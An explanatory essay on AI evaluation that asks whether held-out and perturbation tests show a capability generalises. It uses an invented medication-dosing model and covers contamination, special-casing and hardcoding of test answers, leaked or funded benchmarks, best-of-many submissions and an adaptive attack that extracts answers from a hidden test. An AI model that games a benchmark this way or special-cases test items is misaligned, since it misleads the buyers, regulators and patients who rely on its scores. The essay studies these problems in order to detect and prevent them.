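# Can held-out and perturbation tests show that an AI capability generalises?

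## What the developer claims, and what else could explain the score

AI developers usually support claims about what a system can do with its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Benchmarks make systems easy to compare, and they have shaped the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the "deep learning revolution" in neural networks to a 2012 result on the image-classification benchmark ImageNet. But buyers and regulators care whether an ability generalises, meaning that it carries over to questions outside the benchmark, and the score only describes performance on the questions in it.

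Auditors have two main ways to check whether a capability generalises. A held-out test uses questions that the developer has never seen and that are not in the system's training data. A perturbation test compares scores on the original questions with scores on rewritten versions that need the same ability and are equally difficult. A related method, the counterfactual test, changes a rule or fact of the task so that the familiar answer or method becomes wrong.

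In an invented example, a company sells a language model that calculates medication doses. The model got 368 of 400 questions (92%) right on a public test, and the company markets it for any adult dosing problem. A claim's task population is the full range of problems and conditions it covers, which here means every drug, every adult patient and every way a nurse or pharmacist might phrase the question. The 400 questions are a sample from that population, and the company has not said how they were chosen.

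### Four explanations of one score

The company attributes the score to a general ability. It says the model reads the order, picks the right formula and does the arithmetic, and would do the same for a new patient.

Memorisation could also explain the score. The test is public, so its questions and answers may have been in the model's training data, a problem that researchers call contamination. The model can also learn an answer from a reworded version of the question, which is called soft contamination.

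The model may also have learned patterns peculiar to this test. For example, the test writers may have chosen patient weights that make every dose a round number, or covered thirty drugs with one formula each. A model can learn such patterns from similar material without ever seeing a test question, but they fail elsewhere.

The last possible explanation for the score is special-casing, where the system produces right answers for the test's own cases without solving the general problem. The crudest form is hardcoding, where someone has written the answers into the program.

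| Explanation of the 92% | New questions | Original questions, reworded | Original questions, with a rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Score stays near 92% | Score stays near 92% | Score holds if the new rule is clear and no harder to apply |
| Memorised questions | Score falls to whatever the model can do without memory | Score falls if memory depends on the wording, and may hold otherwise | Score falls, and old answers reappear |
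| Patterns peculiar to this test | Score holds on questions built the same way and falls on others | Score holds unless the rewording removes the pattern | Score falls wherever the pattern still leads to the old answer |
| Special-casing | Score falls, unless the new questions trigger the same special handling | Score falls if the program matches exact text, and may hold if it matches key values | Score falls, and old answers reappear |

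These are tendencies, and some cells separate the explanations better than others. The rewording column separates them least. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, gave two language models of that year extra training on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver must work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. The models coped better when their training puzzles were reworded than when the logic was slightly changed. A model can therefore remember a problem well enough to recognise it when it is reworded, so a good score on reworded dosing questions would not rule out memorisation.

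A drop in score when the rules change is more informative but still ambiguous. When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. They suggest that the models may have a general association between knights and honesty, which is a different fault from remembering particular puzzles. Memorising questions and special-casing would produce almost the same scores on all these tests. Telling those two apart usually requires examining the program or a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did during the test.

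### Memorising and generalising in the same model

The four explanations are not exclusive, and a real score is probably a mixture. Suppose the model has memorised the answers to a share *m* of the test questions and gets a share *g* of the others right by general ability. If memory never fails, and the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest, the score is

score = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*

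Several different models could score 368 out of 400 this way. One has memorised none of the answers and solves 92% of dosing problems. Another has memorised 80 answers and solves 90% of the other 320 problems. A third has memorised 272 and solves only 75% of the other 128. A hospital would want to know *g*, the model's generalised accuracy, but the company has reported benchmark accuracy.

Experiments support the idea of a mixture of memorisation and general skill. Xie and colleagues measured memorisation as the share of all puzzles that a model solved in the original form but failed after a small change. If 300 of the 368 correct dosing answers stayed correct after such a change, the measure would be 68 out of 400, or 17%. Extra training raised the measure to about 50% on training puzzles with eight characters, but it also generally made the models better at unseen puzzles, including puzzles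 with more or fewer characters than any they had trained on.

Later work with smaller, more tightly controlled models points the same way. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, about one in twenty of which had deliberately wrong answers. By the end, the models were nearly perfect both at reproducing the wrong answers and at solving sums they had never seen (the main analysis scored the first digit of each answer). Partway through training, they had given correct results even for the sums with wrong answers in the training data, and they memorised those wrong answers later, building on the arithmetic they had already learned.

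*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) is a theoretical analysis of a simplified learner. Most of the learner's training examples follow a rule, but a fraction ε carry random labels that it can only memorise. Similarly, an English speaker can form "jumped" from "jump" by rule but has to memorise that "go" becomes "went". With enough spare capacity, a model can both learn the rule and memorise the exceptions, although in some types of model the settings that are best for the rule make recall of the exceptions worse. Dosing requires both rules and facts, since multiplying a dose per kilogram by a weight is a rule, while a particular drug's maximum daily dose has to be remembered or looked up. Memorisation is therefore not a fault in itself in a dosing model, but it makes the score misleading when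 the model has memorised the test.

Nor is there a clean line between remembering and working something out. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, took an open model with seven billion parameters and removed the parts of certain layers that mattered least across a broad sample of text, on the theory that such parts serve a few specific examples. They then compared scores before and after:

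| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Answering from a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out exactly the same steps as it had before the edit, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Dose calculation draws on arithmetic and recalled facts, which both fall in the middle of this range. The researchers leave open whether the model had memorised sums or whether arithmetic depends on narrow, easily damaged mechanisms. The model was also small by today's standards.

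Exposure also varies in degree. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still need to reason to solve a fourth problem, while the second may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern to solve its 10,001st, even though it has never seen that exact question. Whether this counts against the dosing company depends on what it promised. Pattern completion may be good enough if hospitals will only ever ask questions of the familiar type, but it won't be if they will ask other types too.

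### A claim that a test can refute

The claim that a system "calculates doses correctly for any adult dosing problem" is hard to refute, because the company can respond to any error by saying that the question was unusual, that the user left something out, or that a newer version has fixed the fault. A testable claim rules out these replies by specifying in advance the task population, the conditions of use, the accuracy promised, the margin allowed and the version of the system.

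The task population comes first because "any adult dosing problem" covers so many cases. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave six freely available chatbots three cases of kidney impairment between July and September 2025. One patient was a 25-year-old woman with a severe acute kidney injury who needed an antibiotic; the other two were children. Across the cases, the chatbots agreed with the dosing literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% to 94% by chatbot. Three cases tested on last year's free products cannot show a buyer how good current models are, but they do show that the developer should state explicitly whether the claim covers patients like these. The researchers add that even experts often recommend a range of doses in such cases, so some of the problems the claim covers have no single right answer to score against.

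Conditions of use cover what the model has to hand and how people put questions to it, and they can have a large effect on the score. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, re-examined a public test of 55 clinical calculators, the formulas and scoring systems that doctors use for things like kidney function. Each question gives a patient description, and the model has to calculate the result. GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, scored 51.9% on the 1,100 questions with the standard prompt and 81.5% when the formula was added. If a dosing company tests its product with a drug reference attached but sells it without one, or the reverse, the score doesn't measure the product it sells.

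The developer's claim also has to specify whether a user gets one answer or the best of several, because repeating a prompt can change the answer. When Hambrick and colleagues gave the same chatbot the same prompt three times, the recommended daily dose sometimes stayed the same and sometimes varied by as much as 1,000%.

An accuracy score needs a definition of a correct answer, such as a dose within 5% of the reference value, and a breakdown by patient group. Suppose 40 of the 400 questions concern patients with poor kidney function. A model could score 92% by answering all 360 other questions correctly but only 8 of those 40. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a study of older patients, Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026) set out to test whether the quality of a chatbot's answers depends on kidney function and on how complex the medication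 is.

The margin, which statisticians call an equivalence margin, is the largest drop in score that would still be too small to matter. The parties have to fix it before testing, because afterwards they could choose one that suits the results. The version has to cover the surrounding software as well as the model. Two of the six products in *User Beware*, Microsoft Copilot and OpenEvidence, gave no information about which version was answering, so nobody can repeat those tests on the same system or say whether the results still apply.

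Put together, the company's claim might become:

> For 92% of dosing orders for adult inpatients, Version 3.1 gives a dose within 5% of the answer that two pharmacists agree on. It has one attempt per question and can use the hospital's drug reference and a calculator. Accuracy is no more than 3 percentage points lower for patients with impaired kidney function, or at hospitals that supplied no training data.

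Accuracy of 85% at a new hospital, on enough orders to rule out bad luck, would refute this claim. It is narrower than the sales claim because it leaves out patients at home and orders on which pharmacists disagree. If the company refuses to sign even the narrower version, that would be useful information for a regulator before any testing.

### How far the ability has to carry

For decades, researchers tested generalisation by splitting one collection of data at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on language systems in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They described models that reached human-level scores on random splits but did poorly when the topic, the style or the population of speakers changed. Some had relied on simple shortcuts that worked only within the original collection. The review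 distinguishes six types of generalisation, but four levels are enough for an auditor of the dosing model.

The nearest kind of generalisation is to new questions from the same source. The team that wrote the public test writes another 400 questions by the same method, and the model answers them. A high score is evidence that the model did not simply memorise the public questions, but it does little to rule out reliance on patterns peculiar to the test, because the new questions share those patterns.

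The next level is generalisation to new sources, such as real orders from a hospital that had no part in writing the test. A US case shows how far accuracy can fall between the previous level and this one. Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, advertised accuracy of over 98% across all types of text. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, the underlying model had been trained or tuned only for academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing content. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) reports accuracy of around 53% on non-academic AI-written text. Even a genuine high score on academic text would therefore not have shown that the detector worked for those customers. These were allegations in a case that Workado settled, and the FTC's final order forbids the company to advertise such accuracy without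 competent and reliable evidence.

Generalisation to changed conditions means performing the same task under different circumstances, such as abbreviations and typing errors in the order, a weight in pounds, new guidance on a drug, or a patient whose kidneys are failing. The last level is generalisation to other tasks, which for the dosing model would include choosing which drug to give. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) distinguishes new examples of a task from tasks outside the range covered in training.

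The sales claim requires the capability to generalise to new questions, new sources and changed conditions. It does not require generalising to other tasks, provided the company says which calculations count as dosing. Converting a patient from one opioid to another, or planning a gradual withdrawal, might or might not count. The 92% by itself is evidence only about questions from the same source, and only if none of the 400 questions were in the training data.

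More questions of the same kind would not be enough to support the developer's broad claim. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out that no fixed benchmark can represent the full range of uses of a general-purpose language model. This is a reason to narrow the claim to a population of uses that someone can sample.

### Whether the test measures dosing at all

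A system can keep its score through all of these changes even if the test measures the wrong thing. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. The classic paper, by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, dates from 1955. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues for applying the idea to AI because users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

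A measurement can lose validity at several points between the idea of a capability and the final score. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) uses a four-level scheme from political science to locate these points. For the dosing model, the levels would be the loose idea of being good at dosing, a precise definition of that idea, the 400 questions with their scoring rule, and the score of 92%. The company has all of these except the precise definition.

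Krohn-Grimberghe concludes from the jump after adding the formula that the clinical-calculator test mostly measures whether a model remembers formulas and does precise arithmetic. He attributes about 30 percentage points of the test's difficulty to recall, between 5 and 13 to arithmetic, and only 3 to 5 to finding the right values in the patient's notes, the step closest to clinical skill. The split is rough because it compares different models and his baseline model may have used a programming tool for some sums. But the main effect is too large for these problems to explain. A second model, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 questions. He also found more than 20 errors in the test's calculators, and some of these errors had put wrong answers into the answer key. One misspelt word in the code removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it, so a model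 that matched such a key perfectly would be wrong about those patients.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of how common such weaknesses are. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out papers that did not test the abilities of language models, which left 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, they answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, how its creators chose the questions and scored the answers, and what they concluded.

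Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Roughly half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". (The paper gives 47.8%, but the counts in its appendix, 225 contested and 203 agreed, put the share slightly above half.) Dosing should be less contested than harmlessness, because pharmacists can usually say what a correct dose is.

Sampling was weaker. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only questions from datasets that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with an exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict performance on larger numbers. A dosing test that borrows its questions from a nursing exam could have the same flaw. Fewer than 10%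 of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% offered any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure.

The review supports a milder verdict than the conclusion of *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that the lack of such evidence leaves many benchmarks "largely useless". In their worked example, the reviewers judged the school mathematics test GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, despite probable contamination, but doubtful as a measure of general logical reasoning. They also judged that the conclusions in most papers stayed within the scope of the paper's own definition. The overreach tends to come later, when somebody else quotes the score to support a larger claim, as the dosing company has done.

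The percentages are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies write and publish themselves. A firm selling a dosing model may well be quoting one of those.

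## Building a held-out test and keeping it unseen

To check the rewritten claim, an auditor needs a held-out test. The auditor can write questions in private, collect questions newer than the model, or build a new version of the public test using its original method.

### Where new questions come from

Writing questions in private gives the auditor the most control. Pharmacists can match the questions to the drugs, patients and phrasings that the claim covers, and can include enough people with kidney disease to score that group separately. The main drawback is the labour. If two pharmacists each spend 15 minutes on every question, 400 questions take 200 hours.

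Keeping questions private also makes a test harder to trust. Krohn-Grimberghe found the misspelt word that corrupted a clinical-calculator test because he could read its code, but outsiders can't check a secret answer key. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that some organisations that run private benchmarks have a conflict of interest, because they also sell access or consulting and could shape a test to favour paying clients.

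It is easier to use questions written after the model was trained. A hospital could supply orders that doctors wrote after the company froze Version 3.1, so they could not have been in its training data. Testers would have to trust the company's freeze date and make sure the model has no web search during the test. Even then, a new order may repeat one in the training data, because doctors prescribe the same antibiotic at the same dose every day.

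The larger difficulty is that old and new questions differ in more than age. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. GPT-4 had probably memorised the older problems, but the recent ones may also have been harder, and ten of each is a very small sample. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes earlier work on several collections of texts that researchers had divided by date. A simple classifier could often tell the older texts from the newer ones without querying any language model, because topics and style had changed.

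Braun considers a comparison set fair if an analyst who sees only the text of a question can do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. An auditor can check this by training a simple text classifier on the two sets. If the classifier beats chance, a difference in the dosing model's scores could come from the differences in text that the classifier used.

A new test built by the original procedure is meant to meet that standard. This is practical only if the original authors documented how they chose patients, wrote questions and determined the correct answers. The new test will also have the original's faults, and a small change in procedure can make it harder than the original.

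### Splitting one pool into twins

The authors can make a better comparison if they plan it before they publish anything. They write 800 questions instead of 400, split them at random, publish one half and keep the other private. Because the split is random, the halves have the same expected difficulty, style and mix of patients. A clearly higher score on the public half is evidence that exposure helped the model.

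Braun thinks the only way to make two test sets exactly comparable is to split one pool of questions at random. His method also requires the researcher to control training, so that they know the model saw one half. Auditors rarely have that control, so they cannot be sure why a model scores equally on the public and private halves. The model may never have seen the public half, or may have seen it and gained nothing, and in either case the public score is a fair guide to how well it answers questions of that kind. But the private half may also have leaked, in which case both scores could be inflated.

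If the writers made five versions of one question by changing the patient's weight, all five belong in the same half of the split, because otherwise the published versions would reveal the secret ones. With 400 questions in each half, a model that is right about 90% of the time will often score two points higher on one half than the other by chance, and occasionally more than four, so a gap of three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

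Writing a private twin for a public test doubles the writing work, and nobody can make an exact twin for a test that is already public. Braun points out that most benchmarks have no twin. Because the same writers produce both halves, even the private half can't test whether a capability generalises to new sources.

### What two rebuilt tests showed

When a benchmark has no matching unseen test set, researchers have to build one. By 2019, models had been tested on the same ImageNet images for years, and many people suspected that the field had tuned its models to them. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's original sources, asked crowd workers what each one showed, and chose 10,000 new images to match the original selection.

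Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, but the ranking of the models barely changed. A point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If models had improved mainly by adapting to the old images, the latest gains should have been smaller on the new ones. The team concluded that the new images were a little harder. When they instead chose the images that workers recognised most consistently, models did slightly better than on the original test.

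Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained much of the drop in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). The 2019 team had matched old and new images by the share of workers who recognised them, but had estimated that share from only a few workers per image. Some new images were included because those few workers happened to recognise them, and these images were harder than their estimates suggested. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from how the new test set was built, even though it was a careful copy with thousands of images.

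GSM1k, a test modelled on the school mathematics test GSM8K, gave a different result. Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models. As Braun explains, the new problems matched the originals on how often humans solved them, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

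Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (the paper's first version reported 13). In several families, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, models of nearly every size did worse. The scores of the leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, dropped little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But the models with the largest drops could still solve many of the new problems.

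The two rebuilds suggest that giving both versions of a test to several models can help show whether a score fell because of memorisation or because the new version is harder. A harder version should lower every model's score, while memorisation should cause a drop only in models that memorised the public test. Suppose the dosing model falls from 92% on the public test to 80% on the copy, and four comparison models fall by 5 points on average. Harder questions probably account for about 5 points of the dosing model's 12-point drop, and the other 7 need another explanation.

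This subtraction is only a rough guide, because harder questions may hurt weak models more than strong ones, and comparison models that have also memorised the public test will make the dosing model look better than it should. The best comparison models are those whose training ended before the public test appeared.

Both studies are now outdated as evidence about AI models, and school mathematics has become too easy to separate the leading ones. In *MathArena* (2025), Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues tested that year's reasoning models on problems from mathematics competitions soon after they were released. They found strong signs of contamination on the 2024 edition of AIME, a US competition for school students, but the best models still did well on harder competitions from 2025.

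### How a test stops being secret

Developers sometimes have access to a test because they paid for it. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, original mathematics problems. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the project. OpenAI could see many of the problems and their solutions, and some of the mathematicians who contributed problems said they hadn't known this. An Epoch director said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

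OpenAI's access doesn't show that it broke the agreement, but outsiders couldn't check. Epoch responded by holding back the solutions to about 50 problems so it could score them separately. This is weaker than holding back the problems, because a company that has the questions can solve them or collect training material on the same topics.

The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, compared with 25% in OpenAI's test the previous December. But OpenAI had tested a different model, allowed it more computing power and used a different set of problems. A gap between a developer's score and an independent one is evidence of exposure only if the model, the conditions and the questions are comparable.

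Running a test can also expose it. An auditor usually reaches a commercial model through an API, a connection that sends each question to the developer's computers, where the developer may log it. Truong and colleagues compare this with the SAT, the US college entrance exam, whose candidates can take away only the few questions they remember. A contract can forbid logging, but the auditor has to trust the developer to honour it, and a question may still reach the training data by accident.

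The organisers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, dealt with this risk by keeping two hidden sets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) reports that they ran o3 only on the "semi-private" set, and not on the fully held-out one, because of the concern about APIs. A dosing auditor could likewise use one set of questions for tests through the API and save another for a safer setting. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the auditor can avoid the problem by running the test on its own machines.

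### Scores leak information too

A test can become less useful even if no outsider reads its questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) treat the case as "benchmark hacking" because Meta then published the top-scoring variant.

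Suppose the dosing company submits 27 versions to the same hidden test of 400 questions, and each version is really right 85% of the time. Luck moves each score by a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The best of 27 independent scores is, on average, about two standard errors above the true score, so the company could report nearly 89% without having improved anything. That gain is larger than the 3-point margin in its claim. In practice the gain would be smaller, because versions of the same model share many mistakes.

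A developer can gain much more by using the scores to decide what to try next. Suppose the questions asked only whether a dose was safe. Someone who knew no medicine could fill in 101 answer sheets by tossing a coin, submit them all, and reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half. If they then took the majority answer to each question across all 101 sheets, the combined sheet would score about 66% on those 400 questions and 50% on any others. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack of this kind.

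Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a defence in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The keeper of the hidden test compares a system's score on it with the system's score on data the developer already has. If the two are close, the developer gets back only the score on its own data, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden questions. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added. The keeper gives out a fixed number of these noisy scores and then retires the test, so a developer who doesn't overfit can ask many more times than one who does.

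The method suits matched twins because the public half can serve as the developer's data. But its guarantees hold only if the test is large. With 400 questions, the noise needed to protect the questions could also hide a 3-point drop. A regulator with a small test would do better to allow one scored attempt per version, report only a pass or fail, and replace the questions after a few uses.

### Testing a model without showing it the questions

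Bucknall and colleagues call the wider difficulty a mutual privacy problem. The auditor wants to run the model without revealing the questions, and the developer wants the test done without handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a pilot of a system meant to satisfy both. The evaluators were AVERI, a US AI-auditing non-profit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft, and the benchmarking consortium MLCommons supplied AVERI's questions.

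The system runs inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read it. The chip can also sign a fingerprint of the software that is running. Outsiders compare that fingerprint with the one they expect, and a changed program gives a different one. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the questions and any grading code.
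2. One side rents and starts the enclave. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides ask for the signed fingerprint and check it before they send anything secret.
4. If their programs have to fit together, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to develop against.
5. Both sides upload their material through encrypted connections, and may black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
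6. Each side reviews the other's code. A tool checks that the blacked-out parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025 that fitted on a single graphics chip. AVERI's questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had ever processed them. They covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI held the means to decrypt the questions and outputs, and its staff graded the answers. Singapore's institute used its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

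The pilot goes well beyond a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial used only GPT-2, an old public model, and part of an open dataset, so neither side risked exposing anything confidential. In the 2026 pilot, two organisations trusted the system with a commercial model and an unpublished test.

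The double-blind setup does not guarantee that the test prompts stay hidden from Google. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical report makes a weaker claim. Gemini needed some proprietary code that Google could not replace in time, so the reviewers couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google publishes the source code and expected values for the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't rebuild the system to confirm what its fingerprint represents. Google's own services also signed and verified the report that contains the fingerprint.

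These gaps matter more because Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test in the pilot. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not work together against them. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but an auditor who distrusted Google would have had to trust it at several points. Using a cloud provider with no stake in the result and an independent verification service would remove much of that dependence.

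The pilot also doesn't show how capable Gemini is. It tested safety, and MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential account of the results and that nobody published a score. An enclave prevents a new leak, but it can't show that the questions were secret beforehand or that the training data contained nothing like them. MLCommons has published 1,200 demonstration prompts for AILuminate, so any developer can practise on the same kind of question. A fingerprint from the test also doesn't show that customers get the same model. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap versions between an audit and a sale.

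An enclave appeals to the dosing company because it could also protect patients. A hospital could test the model on real orders without showing them to the company. Trask and colleagues cite an estimate from Nvidia's engineers that encryption would add less than 5% to the computing work. Most of the cost comes from legal agreements and code review, which a small hospital might struggle to afford.

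### Whether private tests last longer

Keeping a benchmark private may not protect it from saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones. They count a benchmark as saturated when the leading models score so close together, near the highest score yet reached, that it can no longer separate them. By this measure, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation.

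Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is far too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be from about 7% to 93%. The study also compared benchmarks at one point in time, so it did not directly measure how fast public or private benchmarks saturate.

The measure itself depends heavily on one choice. It takes the gap between the best model and the fifth best and divides it by the standard error of that gap:

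saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

An index near 1 means that the models are indistinguishable. To keep huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, which treats a test of 400 questions as if it had 20. If the best model scored 92% on such a test and the fifth best 88%, the index would be 0.84, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.03, which counts as low. When the researchers tried both methods, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same category. The comparison of public with private benchmarks is therefore less sensitive to the choice of method than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

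More importantly, saturation and contamination are different problems. A secret dosing test would saturate if five companies all built models that calculated doses correctly. A leaked test might still separate the models well if some had memorised more of it than others. Secrecy helps prevent models from scoring well by memorising the test, and the study doesn't measure that benefit.

The findings of Akhtar and colleagues give a reason not to rely on one secret test for years. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated than newer ones, although the raw trend with age was not statistically significant, and larger benchmarks were less saturated than smaller ones. The researchers suspect that developers adapt to a familiar format even when they can't see the questions, and they recommend updating benchmarks regularly, including by rotating hidden subsets.

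An auditor can rotate questions and still be open about the test. Truong and colleagues propose keeping the questions, answers and scoring thresholds private, but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. The US standards institute NIST has long kept its face-recognition test data from vendors while publishing its protocols and results. For the dosing test, the auditor could publish the list of drugs, the mix of patients and how pharmacists settle disagreements. Publishing each set of questions once it is retired would let outsiders check the answer key for mistakes, but it would also give developers more material to practise on.

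## Checking whether the questions or close relatives were in training

The dosing company's 92% comes from a public test, so the auditor also needs to know whether those 400 questions, or close relatives of them, were in the model's training data. The most direct check is to search that data. An auditor who cannot see it can prompt the model to recite the questions, or compare its behaviour on them with its behaviour on questions that were not in training.

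### Searching the training data

Most developers search for matching text and delete what they find. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a test question and a training document, and for GPT-4 it looked for shared strings of 50 characters. These filters catch copies, but Arena, which runs a public ranking of AI models, showed that paraphrasing or translating a question is enough to get past them.

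A semantic duplicate is a training example that poses the same problem as a test question in different words. For example, the training example might ask for "gentamicin at 5 mg/kg for a man who weighs 70 kg", and the test question might ask "how many milligrams a 70-kilogram male patient needs at five per kilogram". The two share almost no text, but a model that has learned to answer one can answer the other.

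Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such examples in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They chose Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the much larger first-stage data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A program converted every passage and test question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. For each question, the team took 100 of the closest passages from each of five datasets, and a language model judged whether each passage posed the same problem.

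The search found at least one semantic duplicate for every question in MBPP, a test of short Python programming tasks, and for 75.9% of the problems in a test drawn from the competition site Codeforces. Developers' usual filters would have removed few of these duplicates. Together, all the filters the team tried caught 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

The 100% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. This includes examples that pose a more general problem. One MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code probably contains one. A pharmacology textbook would likewise contain semantic duplicates of many dosing questions, even if nobody had leaked the test.

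The Codeforces figure is less certain. Each problem had up to 500 candidate passages, so a judge that wrongly accepted even 1% of them would give nearly every problem a false duplicate. The team therefore had a stronger model recheck the pairs that the first judge had accepted. The figure probably also leaves out some real duplicates, because the search covered only 1% of the first-stage data and a manual check found that the first judge had missed some.

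Exact copies can get through filtering too. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data and reported a score on ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles, but the team found at least 49.5% of the test word for word in data from the last stage of training. The developers have since corrected the error.

When an auditor can't search the training data, a gap between a model's results on older and newer tests can hint at exposure. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares a model called Soofi S with four other open models. Soofi S beat the next-best model by 10.8 points on HumanEval, an old public test of short Python functions, and by 13.4 points on a German version of MBPP. But it trailed Olmo 3 on LBPP, which its developers class as a "contamination-aware" test. Exposure to the older tests could produce this pattern, but so could a weakness at the kind of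 problem LBPP contains, and the scores alone don't show which.

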